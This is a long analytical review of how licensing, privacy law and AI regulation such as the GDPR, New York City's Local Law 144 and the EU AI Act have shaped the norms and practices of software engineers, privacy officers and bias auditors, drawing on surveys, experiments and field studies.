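The researchers found no statistically significant difference in any of the eleven cases, among either students or professionals. In one case, participants could copy company data to a personal drive to work at home, or stay late at the office. Five of the 49 professionals who had seen the code chose to copy the data, as did six of the 56 who had not. The result did not change when the researchers left out students who had barely looked at the code.

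The test was fairly weak. The comparison group had also read that the company cared about ethics, the choices were hypothetical, and the groups were too small to rule out a modest effect. Several earlier studies in other fields found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, though others did not.

McNamara and colleagues did find that knowing about a real scandal seemed to matter. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen case, and none of the 19 students who recognised it would write the cheating software. Students who didn't mention the scandal were significantly more willing. This evidence is weak, because students who follow the news may differ in other ways, but a well-known disaster may teach engineers more than a list of principles.

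The experiment shows that a code may do very little when people only read it. Sharma's proposal also assumes that the same code would work if a board could enforce it, but the researchers did not test a version with penalties.

### Reasons to doubt a licensing board

Bryan Choi, a law professor, favours treating software developers as professionals in malpractice cases but is sceptical about doing the same for AI engineers, because their field is young and hasn't agreed on standards. Sharma replies that these are reasons to start, because the process would force the field to mature. The ACM's advisers had split over the same question in 1999.

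The history of medicine partly supports Sharma's argument. In the mid-1800s, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, and surgeons probed open wounds with bare, unwashed hands. Licensing and stricter schools helped change that, but doctors also learned from the new science of bacteriology why they should keep their hands clean. AI engineers do not yet have a comparable explanation of why their models behave as they do. Parnas would avoid some of this difficulty by testing what engineers can do instead of what they know, because much of that knowledge goes out of date within a few years.

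Deciding who needs a licence is also hard. Knight and Leveson asked whether the law would cover testers, project managers or spreadsheet users. Sharma would let the board decide and, as in the Hyatt Regency case, make whoever gives final approval responsible for everything from the training data to the safety tests. This makes it clear whom to punish, but no individual can check all the data that goes into a large model, and AI systems are doing more and more of the programming themselves. A licence could still require a human signature, but the person signing might understand very little of the work, and the seal would then become what Edelman called symbolic compliance.

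Sharma's exemption for volunteers creates another gap. A professional ban on publishing capable models would bind engineers at Meta but not an unpaid group that published a similar model.

Milton Friedman's complaint that licences protect incumbents has some basis. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and some requirements are hard to defend. Cosmetologists, for example, need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. In software, the Rice professors feared that a strict law would have barred most leading researchers from advising companies. Sharma concedes that some licences are unjustified, but notes that even severe critics accept them where customers can't judge the quality of a service. AI largely meets that condition, but how hard a licensing exam should be remains an open question.

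Boards can also be lenient with their own members. Critics have called professional discipline "too slow, too secret, too soft, and too self-regulated", and state medical boards often lack the money to monitor doctors. Sharma proposes more funding, as many outsiders as practising engineers on the board, and possibly a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, to enforce the standards. These remedies would probably help, but each gives the government more of the work, and Sharma recommends licensing partly because government is too slow and ill-informed to regulate AI well by itself.

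### The four questions

Civil engineers seem to treat responsibility for a sealed design as a professional duty. After the Hyatt Regency collapse, a committee of their own society, which had no power to fine anyone, insisted on that responsibility. The law came first, because without licensing there would be no seal. Software engineers in Texas and Britain never came to expect their colleagues to hold a licence.

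Engineers who seal plans can stop a building by refusing to sign. This is the clearest example so far of what Abbott called jurisdiction, and it came from laws that reserved a specific task for licensed engineers. Nobody in software gained a similar power to block a release. The Texas board's main power over most programmers was to stop them from calling themselves engineers.

The licence did little for prestige in software. In 1999 Speed suggested to readers that a licence would set them apart from their colleagues in ten years. But employers went on advertising for skills in particular programming languages, and most of the field's leading researchers had no licence and didn't need one. Laplante knew of several companies that wanted licensed staff as a competitive advantage, but evidently too few to draw many people to the exam. The evidence that a licence is worth having is better in civil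 engineering, where four in ten engineers had one even though a project may need only one licensed engineer to sign.

It is hard to tell how much licensing improved building safety, because building codes and inspections also made buildings safer. Licensing also did not prevent the Hyatt Regency collapse, since the engineers were licensed. In software, there is little sign that licensing changed the work, though the Rice professors did report renaming their software engineering course "software construction" because of the Texas rules.

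## Privacy law and the people who write software

Few programmers have ever needed a licence, but most who handle personal data now work under a privacy law. *Defining Privacy Engineering as a Profession* (Samarin, Narla and colleagues, 2025) reports that 144 countries had such a law by early 2025. These laws mostly impose duties on companies, and someone inside each company has to turn those duties into code.

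The best-known privacy law is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018 and covers companies anywhere that offer services to people in the EU. A company may collect only the data it needs and must have a lawful reason, such as the person's consent. It generally may not reuse the data for an unrelated purpose, and it must often delete the data on request. It must also build these protections into its systems from the start, assess risky projects in advance and, in some cases, appoint a data protection officer. Fines can reach 4% of annual turnover, and Meta received a record fine of €1.2 billion in 2023.

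The United States has no equivalent federal law. Separate statutes cover fields such as health and finance, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under American law, companies have mainly been expected to publish a privacy policy and let customers decide whether to accept it.

### Privacy officers and the engineers down the hall

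In 1994 the management scholar H. Jeff Smith published a study of seven American companies, few of which paid any attention to privacy. Some had no privacy policy, and others ignored theirs. Smith blamed vague laws and recommended a stricter, European approach.

Congress did not adopt one, yet within fifteen years many large companies had a chief privacy officer, often a senior executive. Two Berkeley professors, Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, wanted to know why. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), they interviewed American privacy officers whom their peers had named as leaders. Their 2015 book, *Privacy on the Ground*, added Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom.

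The American officers treated the law as a minimum. They talked about keeping customers' trust, and some called themselves stewards of other people's data. They attributed this to the FTC becoming an active privacy regulator, new state laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches, and attention from campaigners and journalists. Some of the officers owed their jobs to FTC cases against their employers. The FTC also kept widening its idea of what was unfair, so following a list of rules was not enough. Companies needed someone who could guess what regulators and customers would object to next, and that person gained influence.

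Mulligan and Bamberger, in *The Modern Privacy Function*, reported that privacy officers had the most power in Germany and the United States. The two countries' laws were very different, but both were ambiguous. According to Penguin's summary of *Privacy on the Ground*, companies in France and Spain, which had more detailed rules, tended to adopt compliance procedures that stayed separate from the rest of the business. Five countries are too few to separate the effect of vague law from other differences between countries such as Germany and Spain, but the pattern is the reverse of what Smith had expected.

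For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), the legal scholar Ari Waldman interviewed forty American technologists and lawyers to find out whether privacy officers' ideas reached the people who built the products. Many thought privacy meant telling users what data a product collected, or encrypting that data. Few engineers remembered discussing their work one to one with a lawyer or privacy specialist.

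Waldman's *Industry Unbound* (2021), based on nearly four years of fieldwork, is much harsher. Waldman argues that technology companies turn privacy law into forms and checklists, and that employees who sincerely care about privacy get used to this and come to think the forms are what the law requires. Engineers, each working on a narrow problem, begin to see privacy as somebody else's job.

In Solove's *Ari Waldman Interview*, Waldman described two companies where the privacy impact assessment, which is supposed to identify dangers to customers before a product is built, had shrunk to a small chart on engineers' desks. One company told engineers to "just check 'no'" in every box. The staff who had written the chart said they had to make things easy for engineers who didn't understand privacy. When privacy professionals discussed these assessments, they talked about the risk that somebody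 would investigate or sue the company.

Waldman also spent more than a week with a privacy team at a medium-sized company. The team produced a very large number of reports and reviews, nearly all of them about consent buttons and more readable privacy policies. But when its members explained why they had gone into privacy work, they described the work much more broadly, and they looked incredulous when he pointed out the difference.

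This is Edelman's symbolic compliance, and Waldman thinks regulators have accepted it. In *Industry unbound* (2022), a review of the book, the law professor Erika Douglas mentions his example of FTC settlements that require a company's encryption to meet "industry standards". The FTC then judges the industry by the industry's own standard. But Douglas complains that Waldman never quite says what standard privacy staff should meet instead. Waldman told Solove, who thinks privacy programmes are generally good, that he would ignore the paperwork and check whether the products protect privacy. That is sensible, but it leaves open how much protection is enough.

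### Why the field studies disagree

The choice of interviewees probably explains much of the disagreement. Bamberger and Mulligan mainly interviewed privacy officers whom other officers admired, which is a good way to learn what the best privacy offices do but not what happens at an ordinary company. An executive who reports to the board is also likely to know more about the company's policies than about its code. For *Designing Without Privacy*, Waldman interviewed the people who wrote the code and the lawyers who drafted the privacy notices.

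The samples had some similarities, however. Bamberger and Mulligan told Solove that they had also interviewed engineers at the same firms, and Waldman's book includes more than 100 interviews with privacy professionals, by Douglas's count. Waldman's method may matter as much as his sample, because he read what the privacy team had written as well as asking about it. If he had only interviewed its members, they might have sounded much like Bamberger and Mulligan's stewards.

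The law had also changed, since the GDPR took effect after Bamberger and Mulligan did their research. The companies Waldman described had to comply with it. He calls the GDPR a "process-oriented law", the kind companies are good at reducing to a checklist. Bamberger and Mulligan had found something similar in France and Spain, so they and Waldman agree more than their conclusions suggest.

Bamberger and Mulligan still disagree with Waldman about the effects of vague law. They argue that it gave capable officers room to do more than the minimum. Waldman, like Edelman, argues that it lets companies decide that they already comply. Either could happen, and the outcome may depend on the regulator. Waldman's interviews with technologists and lawyers suggested that companies were better at making privacy part of design if they had been through a "strong regulatory intervention". He presented this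 result as preliminary, but it fits Short and Toffel's findings about closely watched factories and the case of the university that investigated its drains only after a consent decree.

### A survey of American developers

*From Regulation to Engineering* (Ayalon, Toch and colleagues, 2026) examines how privacy law might influence developers. It reports a survey of 156 developers in the United States, conducted between March and June 2020, about two years after the GDPR took effect. The researchers did not mention privacy when recruiting, to avoid attracting only people who already cared about it.

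The survey measured four things, each with several questions answered on a five-point scale:

- **The GDPR's perceived importance.** Developers said how far they agreed with statements such as "Since the GDPR, privacy issues are more frequently discussed at my work."
- **The organisation's privacy climate.** This is what developers think their employer expects of them. The researchers adapted the questions from a survey of workplace safety, asking, for instance, whether management was sincere about protecting users' data.
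- **Attitudes.** One question was whether systems should let only authorised staff see personal information.
- **Practices.** Developers said how often they built in protections such as restricting access to data.

The researchers then fitted a path model, which estimates all the links between the four measures together and gives each link a coefficient. The coefficient between importance and climate was 0.456, meaning that developers who rated the GDPR's importance one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher tended to rate their company's climate 0.456 standard deviations higher. Where several measures lead to the same outcome, the model compares people who are alike on the others.

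| Link in the model | Coefficient | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR's importance to practices | 0.695 | Yes |
| GDPR's importance to climate | 0.456 | Yes |
| Climate to attitudes | 0.414 | Yes |
| Attitudes to practices | 0.353 | Yes |
| GDPR's importance to attitudes | 0.135 | No |
| Climate to practices | 0.019 | No |

The strength of an indirect path is the product of the coefficients along it. For the path from the GDPR's importance through climate and attitudes to practices, this is 0.456 × 0.414 × 0.353, or about 0.067. A developer who rates the GDPR's importance one standard deviation above average should therefore score about 0.07 standard deviations higher on practices by this route. The direct path predicts a difference of 0.695 standard deviations, about ten times as large. The indirect estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.023 to 0.233.

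Ayalon and colleagues emphasize the indirect path through the climate at work, which is the more interesting one for studying norms. Developers who thought the GDPR was important did not have significantly stronger attitudes once the model controlled for that climate. This fits Nadler's argument that people take in a law through the groups they belong to. But a sample of 156 could easily be too small to detect a modest direct link, and between 79% and 87% of developers agreed with each statement about attitudes, leaving little variation to explain.

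The direct path is harder to interpret. Developers may simply have been doing what the law, or an employer worried about the law, required. Some of the link may also come from the wording. One statement used to measure the GDPR's importance was "Since the GDPR, we are collecting less personal information," and a developer who agrees with it is already describing a privacy practice.

The larger problem is that the survey measured what developers thought of the law, not whether it applied to them. Only 45 of the 156 worked for organisations that operated in Europe. The survey's closest measure of exposure to the GDPR was where an organisation operated. The researchers found that this made no significant difference and dropped it from the model.

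The survey data are also self-reported and were collected at a single point in time. Developers who already cared about privacy may have paid more attention to the GDPR and worked more carefully, so the law may not have changed anyone's behavior. And while 74% said they occasionally or often restricted access to personal data, 43% said they occasionally or often collected as much of it as possible in case they needed it later, which is roughly what the GDPR forbids. The researchers left that answer out of the practices score, partly because it described the opposite of protecting privacy.

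The paper concludes that regulation works and that the EU's AI Act will need a similar climate inside companies. The survey is consistent with both claims but is weak evidence for either.

### Developers in 23 countries

Comparing developers who live under different laws comes closer to testing the law's effect. Prybylo, Haghighi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 362 members of software teams in 23 countries in early 2023 for *Evaluating Privacy Perceptions, Experience, and Behavior of Software Development Teams*. They grouped respondents into the United States and Canada, the EU and the United Kingdom, and everywhere else.

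Managers and developers reported much the same privacy practices in each region, although Europeans were more likely to be familiar with the GDPR (89%, compared with 71% in North America). Between 42% and 44% in each region said their company had a privacy officer or someone similar. The researchers found no significant regional difference in the use of privacy-protecting technology or in whether anybody had carried out a privacy impact assessment. Only 14% of those who answered the question about assessments knew of one, and more than half of them worked outside the EU and the United Kingdom.

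Prybylo and colleagues conclude that an organisation's privacy practices depend mainly on its culture, not on regional regulation. Ayalon and colleagues cite this as a direct comparison of culture with law. But Prybylo's survey never measured culture. The researchers inferred its importance from the lack of regional differences, which they also explain another way in the same paper: the GDPR, American health privacy law and South African law all require a privacy officer or similar role. The GDPR also influences companies far outside Europe. If a firm in Texas follows the same rules as one in Berlin, comparing them will show no effect even if the rules matter a lot.

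The results on privacy officers are more informative. People whose company had a privacy officer were more confident in its privacy and security measures, but they were not significantly more likely to report an impact assessment, and the number of breaches was not significantly different. The link with privacy-protecting technology met the usual threshold for statistical significance, but not the stricter one the researchers used because they were testing 24 hypotheses. Companies may hire an officer after a breach, which could hide some of the benefit. Still, an officer who makes colleagues feel safer without changing much else is close to what Waldman described.

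### A health app with three problems

Surveys rely on what developers say they do, but Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Sorry for bugging you so much*, watched thirty professional developers in Germany work on an app for booking doctors' appointments. The developers had up to five hours, took nearly three and a half on average, and were paid €315 each.

Three of the tasks contained a privacy problem that the instructions didn't point out:

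1. A user had asked for their account to be deleted. Developers had to remove the data from the backups as well as the main database.
2. Doctors wanted to search for treatments that had worked for a given disease. The search had to avoid showing them the records of other doctors' patients.
3. The company wanted to email advertisements to its users. It needed their consent first.

The researchers randomly divided the developers into three groups of ten. The first group's instructions did not mention privacy. The second group's instructions began and ended with a reminder to comply with privacy law. The third group received the same reminders and could also message a certified data protection officer.

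| Group | Fully compliant solutions | Partly compliant solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Not told about privacy | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Told to comply | 3 of 29 | 3 of 29 |
| Told to comply, with an expert available | 7 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

Nobody solved all three problems. Across the groups, 79 of 90 solutions did not fully comply. The reminders and the expert may have helped, but the groups were too small to measure by how much.

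In interviews afterwards, many of the same developers could explain what was wrong. Twenty-eight of the thirty said that patients' data should not be open to every doctor, but only six had written a search that fully prevented this. Twenty-two said the advertisements required consent, but none of the thirteen who had produced a working email function checked for it. The two developers who built a consent check ran close to the time limit and never finished the email function. Being asked about privacy probably reminded developers of what they already knew. Even so, ignorance can't explain all of the failures, and developers who put working features first completed more in the time available.

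Ten developers mentioned faults in the existing app but did not think it was their job to fix them. One said, "it's already in the project, so it's not my fault".

Only four of the ten developers who could consult the expert did so. One of the other six was "kind of afraid of asking too much", and the developer who sent the most messages apologised for being a nuisance. The health physicists at Eastern University avoided this problem by visiting two or three times a month, so nobody had to decide whether a question was worth bothering them with.

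The afternoon in the laboratory differed from a job in that the developers had no colleagues to review their code, did not know the app, and had no real patients or regulator to worry about. Some were students or trainees. But they were working on medical records in a country where the GDPR applied, and two-thirds of them had just read an instruction to obey it. Like the developers who read the ACM's code of ethics, they had been given a principle and mostly did not act on it.

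### The four questions

Developers widely approve of protecting privacy, but there is much less evidence that they expect it of one another. *From Lines of Code to Lines of Policy* (Saha, Stäcker and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that they do, based on interviews with fifteen developers in the EU and the United Kingdom. One, who worked in healthcare, regarded software as unfinished until somebody had documented what data it processed. Another, at a start-up, would not collect more customer data without telling the team. Several took problems to the lawyers without being asked. These developers all worked on projects that needed a privacy policy, so they may have been more careful than most. The thirty developers in Germany mostly finished the feature and left privacy out, and none of these studies found much evidence that developers lose the respect of colleagues for doing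 so.

Lawyers and privacy staff gained some power to stop work. One developer whom Saha and colleagues interviewed said the legal department had strongly advised against a tool, and the team then looked for a different one. Another developer needed the lawyers' approval before collecting more data about the audience. But developers also said that lawyers often heard about a change only if a developer chose to tell them. Under the GDPR, the data protection officer advises and monitors, but the company decides whether to release a product. In Abbott's terms, lawyers and privacy staff have a weak jurisdiction, and they had almost none at the company where engineers ticked "no" in every box.

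The law did much to raise the rank of privacy officers. FTC cases created some of their jobs, and the GDPR requires many companies to have a privacy officer. Breaches and bad publicity also helped. The officers now have a professional society, the IAPP, which gave Bamberger and Mulligan a leadership award (IAPP, *Bamberger, Mulligan talk ‘Privacy on the Ground’*, 2016) and gave a prize to Waldman's paper on how little of the officers' work reached engineers (IAPP, *Digging deeper into privacy on the ground*).

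Privacy engineering has become an occupation since 2010, when one researcher wrote that there did not seem to be any such thing as a privacy engineer. Samarin and colleagues interviewed 27 people in the field, who translate legal duties into technical requirements and argue for them with product teams. Some had chosen the work partly to advance their careers. But the job varies between companies, and employers mostly judge it informally. Ordinary developers may not know that such specialists exist. Prybylo and colleagues found that about 18% of the managers and developers they asked were unsure whether their company had a privacy officer.

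Some of the work did change. Ayalon and colleagues cite research on online tracking which found that the GDPR had affected American websites about as much as European ones. But according to Saha and colleagues, nearly every study that has compared companies' privacy policies with what their programs do with personal data has found discrepancies. Their interviews suggest one reason is that a lawyer helps write the policy, developers keep changing the program, and nobody has the job of checking that the two still agree.

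## Responsible-AI staff and bias auditors under AI laws

Around 2018, many technology companies began trying to find bias in their AI systems, explain the systems' decisions and record how engineers had built them. People in the industry call this work responsible AI. Very few laws required it at the time, so these early efforts roughly show what companies did before AI laws.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn et al., 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who develop AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. All nine authors had written such studies, and five work at Microsoft. They know the field firsthand, but they were partly assessing their own work.

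### From volunteers to job titles

In the early studies, many developers had never tested a system for bias, and those who had usually did so on their own initiative or after a public embarrassment. *Owning Ethics* (2019), by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd, describes the people responsible for ethics at technology companies. According to Deng and colleagues' summary of its findings, companies sometimes told staff to respond to public disasters, and ideally avoid them, rather than actively look for harmful bias. On this account, ethics staff mattered most when the company faced public anger. Some companies adopted fairness tools mainly for the publicity.

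Studies from about 2023 onwards describe responsible-AI work as more regular. Companies have created posts for responsible-AI engineers, designers and policy analysts. Some have a set procedure for bias testing, and some developers now run the tests out of habit. Teams also consider bias earlier, when they decide what a system should predict and which data to use. At some companies, good documentation counts towards employees' performance targets, which gives them a reason to do a tedious task. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought people had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

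The job titles of these staff have improved more than their standing within companies. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than building and releasing products. Specialists often have to work within deadlines and budgets that product teams set, so they check for bias only superficially. Managers resist the work when it would cost money or delay a launch.

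Many of the people doing the work also lack the training for it. In one study, developers tried to make a system fair to women by deleting the column recording each person's sex. This often fails because other data can reveal a person's sex, and it makes the bias harder to measure. In another study, developers ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the system was fair.

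Most of this research relies on interviews, which were the main method in 106 of the studies; only two used controlled experiments. People who agree to talk about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do, and most of the practitioners interviewed in 2024 were not those interviewed in 2019. Few of the studies deal specifically with generative AI. The trend towards regular procedures appears in so many papers that it is probably real, but interviews can't show how much of it any law caused.

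### Hiring before the law arrives

Deng and colleagues argue that companies respond to laws they expect as well as laws already in force, and that the prospect of regulation often leads them to adopt internal policies, create specialist roles and spend money on oversight. Responsible-AI staff use this prospect to win arguments. A manager who would reject an ethical case for more bias testing may approve the testing if the company might otherwise be unable to sell its product in Europe. This argument works best in companies that already have a strong legal department.

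This is plausible, but the evidence comes largely from practitioners explaining how they persuade their managers. The review gives no figures for jobs created or budgets increased because of an expected law. Staff also cite the company's reputation and customers' wish to understand how a product reaches its decisions. The improvement began to show in studies from 2023, when the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, but ChatGPT had also just brought AI into the daily news.

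A budget won this way is also not evidence of an expressive effect, because the managers are reacting to a penalty, even though it is still some years off. Among developers themselves, studies consistently found that Europeans were more aware of responsible AI, and they often said they had learned about it through the GDPR. Australians mentioned their government's AI Ethics Principles, which are voluntary, so a government can apparently draw developers' attention to a subject without threatening penalties. But the review defines awareness only as recognising that the subject exists and matters to the organisation.

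Privacy and anti-discrimination laws already applied in finance, healthcare and recruitment. A small number of studies of these fields found that companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the skills to do it. Edelman's theory of symbolic compliance predicts this, and Deng and colleagues cite Edelman when they warn that the new roles and committees could also become symbolic.

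### New York requires an audit

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, requires independent bias audits of certain software that employers use to choose whom to hire or promote. An auditor must check the software every year for differences by race and sex. The employer must publish the results and tell applicants that it uses the software. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

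The main calculation is the impact ratio. If the software passes 50 of every 100 men to the next stage but only 35 of every 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. Under a federal rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and may prompt an investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it lets an employer whose software scores 0.3 publish the figure and keep using the software.

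The law covers software only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially" assists it. This means the software's score must be the only factor in a decision, count for more than any other factor, or overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Two employers could therefore use identical software, and only the one that gave the score more weight would need an audit. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) attributes this narrow definition to industry lobbying and reports that most companies considered their tools exempt.

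*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports how many employers had published bias audits and notices to applicants. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit.

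The students found no published audit for about 95% of employers, but Wright and colleagues point out that this doesn't show how many broke the law. An employer might not use such software, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its software, or might have hidden the report somewhere the students didn't look. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can't distinguish a company that is breaking the law from one that the law doesn't cover. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the others said it used such software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

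The published audits also looked suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors told Groves's team that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that line. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. At least one employer published a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and later took it down, though it may have done so because it stopped using the software in New York.

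Employers have a good reason to hide a bad result, because a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. Fines for not publishing would total at most about $547,500 a year, assuming the city penalises one violation every day at the top rate. A discrimination case can cost much more, so a lawyer might reasonably advise an employer to risk the fines.

### A city that didn't look very hard

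In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city department in charge had handled complaints badly and done inaccurate checks. According to the comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI.

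The comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same 32 companies where the department had found one problem, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The law's vagueness therefore can't fully excuse how little the department found.

*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city accepted most of the recommendations. Timko and Schmidt, who wrote it, work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. If stricter enforcement leads to many more audit reports, employers were probably ignoring the law before, but if it leads to only a few, the law's narrow definition is probably the larger problem.

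The law did little to change norms. Lane and colleagues' work on legal thresholds suggests this is because even a determined applicant usually can't tell whether an employer has broken it. The four-fifths rule is much easier to apply. It isn't part of the law, but auditors brought it up in most of the interviews for *Auditing Work*. They considered it a flawed target that they had to address anyway because their clients cared about it.

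### An occupation or a market for certificates

A legal duty to hire an independent expert could have turned bias auditors into a respected occupation. Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024, while the market was taking shape. The interviewees disagreed widely about who was a legitimate auditor, and the researchers identified four roles that auditors played. The law requires auditors to be independent but specifies little about what they must know.

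The auditors also found it hard to get data. Employers usually rent hiring software from another company, which holds the information an auditor needs, but the law does not require that company to provide it. Unlike an INPO inspector, who could spend two weeks at a nuclear plant watching people work, a bias auditor might have to negotiate for data.

The city's rules specify what an audit must report but leave much to the auditor, including how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). An established profession could fill such gaps with its own standards, but bias auditors have no agreed standards. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) acknowledges this and proposes some. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), who studied AI audits more broadly, called the field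 "muddled and imprecise".

Where the law is specific, the work can be fairly mechanical. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their auditing firm, Eticas, built to help employers comply. While adapting it from the firm's broader method for finding bias, they ran into problems with the law's choice of measures, the groups it covers and the reliability of the data. Some auditors evidently have higher standards than the law requires, but a client who only wants to satisfy the city has little reason to pay for a stricter audit.

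So far, the law has mostly created a small market for certificates. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that a public tracker listed audits from only 25 companies more than a year after the law took effect. According to AI Audits USA, three firms have produced over half of the published reports. The employer chooses and pays the auditor, and can keep the result private. Auditors who annoy their clients may lose work, but no professional body can stop an auditor who does a poor job from doing more audits.

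Supporters of the law can fairly say that the published reports contain information nobody had before, and Wright and colleagues agree. Supporters can also fairly say that two or three years is a short time to build an occupation, but this argument would be more persuasive if the law gave auditors something to build on, such as a qualification or the right to see the software company's data. Employers don't need an auditor's approval to use a hiring tool, whereas civil engineers gained their standing partly because projects need their seal before work can begin.

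### Who benefits from this requirement?

Most developers encounter AI law as a list of things to do, usually from a colleague, and will never meet a bias auditor. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes how one team reacted to such a list. Jarvers was responsible for complying with AI rules at an AI start-up that makes software for training and supporting industrial workers. In November 2025, he spent 90 minutes going through 14 duties drawn from the EU's AI Act with eight colleagues, seven of them engineers or developers.

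Most of these duties apply to products in the Act's high-risk category. The company had no such products, so it was largely preparing for rules that might bind it later. The team discussed how much each duty would achieve and how much work it would take.

| Duty | Developers' rating | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep automatic logs | High impact, high effort | Install software that traces what the AI did |
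| Tell users they are dealing with AI | High impact, low effort | Check what the product already tells them |
| Let people oversee the AI | High impact, low effort | Write down how the product already does this |
| Write technical documentation | Low impact, high effort | Draw diagrams of the system |
| Run a formal risk-management process | Low impact, high effort | Update the existing process |

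The developers liked the logging duty because they already wanted better logs. The team had relied on customers' often incomplete descriptions of errors, and with logs it could trace what had happened. The duty to tell users they were dealing with AI took almost no work because the product's labels and introductory messages already did so.

Technical documentation was much less popular. The developers called its value beyond compliance "negligible". They already looked for risks when they tested and reviewed code, and saw the formal process as something for auditors. Some duties were also unclear. The company used other firms' models and didn't train its own, so it struggled to work out what the rules on training data required. A simplified documentation form for small companies still hadn't appeared eighteen months after the Act became law.

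Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos conclude that developers took a requirement seriously if it helped users or made their own work easier, and tended to treat it as a formality if it seemed to help only auditors and regulators. One developer said afterwards that governance now seemed "less like a necessary evil", but seven of the eight developers still agreed that it competed with product quality for time and money.

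The colleague whose job was to promote compliance ran this one friendly meeting at a small company, and the researchers followed what happened for only eight weeks. The result is more credible because Evans and Silbey found much the same among laboratory scientists.

The duties that developers respect least include documentation, which regulators need because outsiders can't check a company's work without it. The researchers suggest presenting documentation as a way for engineers to understand and improve their own system. This may help when documentation does have that benefit, but developers will probably notice if it doesn't.

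### A policy with and without a penalty

Even developers who want to comply may not know how. Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, ran two experiments with 194 graduate students in a course on building software with machine learning. Most had already worked or interned as data scientists or done research in the field. Each spent about eight hours on a homework assignment about an imaginary device that photographs a patient's eye and uses AI to look for damage caused by diabetes. The students had to explain both the device in general, as a handbook might, and an individual diagnosis.

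Participants also received a policy to follow. In the first experiment, with 124 students, the researchers randomly varied its wording. Some students got one sentence adapted from a White House document on AI rights, and others also got a detailed list of requirements. Some versions gave a purpose, either preserving people's dignity or helping people work with AI, and others gave none. Students assessed their own compliance, which did not affect their grades.

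The policy's wording made very little difference. Most students described what they already understood, such as the model's accuracy, whether or not their version of the policy asked for it. Many claimed to have complied when they clearly hadn't. The policy's stated purpose had no detectable effect, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes a law will change engineers' ideas of good work by stating a worthy aim.

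In the second experiment, 70 students got the detailed policy and the researchers graded them on compliance. These students met more of the requirements, but only 20% told patients what personal data the device had used. The explanations hardly improved. In both experiments, nearly nine in ten of the explanations written for patients would have made sense only to someone who knew machine learning. For example, one student explained a diagnosis by printing a long row of numbers for the pixels along the top edge of the photograph.

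The penalty did help in one respect. When students had to write about limitations and possible harm, they were more likely to consider how people would use the device, especially in the general explanations. A specific requirement can evidently make engineers consider something they would otherwise omit.

The task was hard but possible. One student's handout told the patient plainly that the scan showed a serious condition that could cause blindness, and that they should see a specialist urgently. Other students resented being asked. One argued that engineers should spend their time "working on actual systems", and that nobody normally expects software experts to write perfect English. That student did not see explaining a system to the people it affects as part of being a good engineer.

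Nahar and colleagues tested students, who had no doctors or designers to consult and no real patients. The comparison between the two experiments is also weaker than the one within the first, because the second took place in a different semester and the researchers told students exactly who their readers were. Still, the work adds to the study of the ACM's code of ethics, which had no penalties, by showing that a penalty made students do more of what the policy said but did not teach them to do it well.

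### The four questions

Testing for bias and documenting models became routine at some companies before most AI laws took effect, so those laws can't fully explain the practices, though companies that expected them had a reason to start early. There is less evidence that developers think badly of colleagues who skip the work. In New York, employers clearly did not come to expect one another to publish audits. A few published one while insisting that the law did not cover them, more likely out of caution than conscientiousness.

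Neither responsible-AI staff nor bias auditors gained much power to stop a project or the use of a tool. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos cite a 2023 study that found ethics staff relied on diplomacy because they had no formal authority, and took personal risks when they pressed a point. Some companies have set up boards to review AI projects, but Deng and colleagues report that such boards are rare and often lack clear authority. New York City gave its auditors a task but very little of what Abbott calls jurisdiction, since they can't stop an employer from using a tool, whatever they find.

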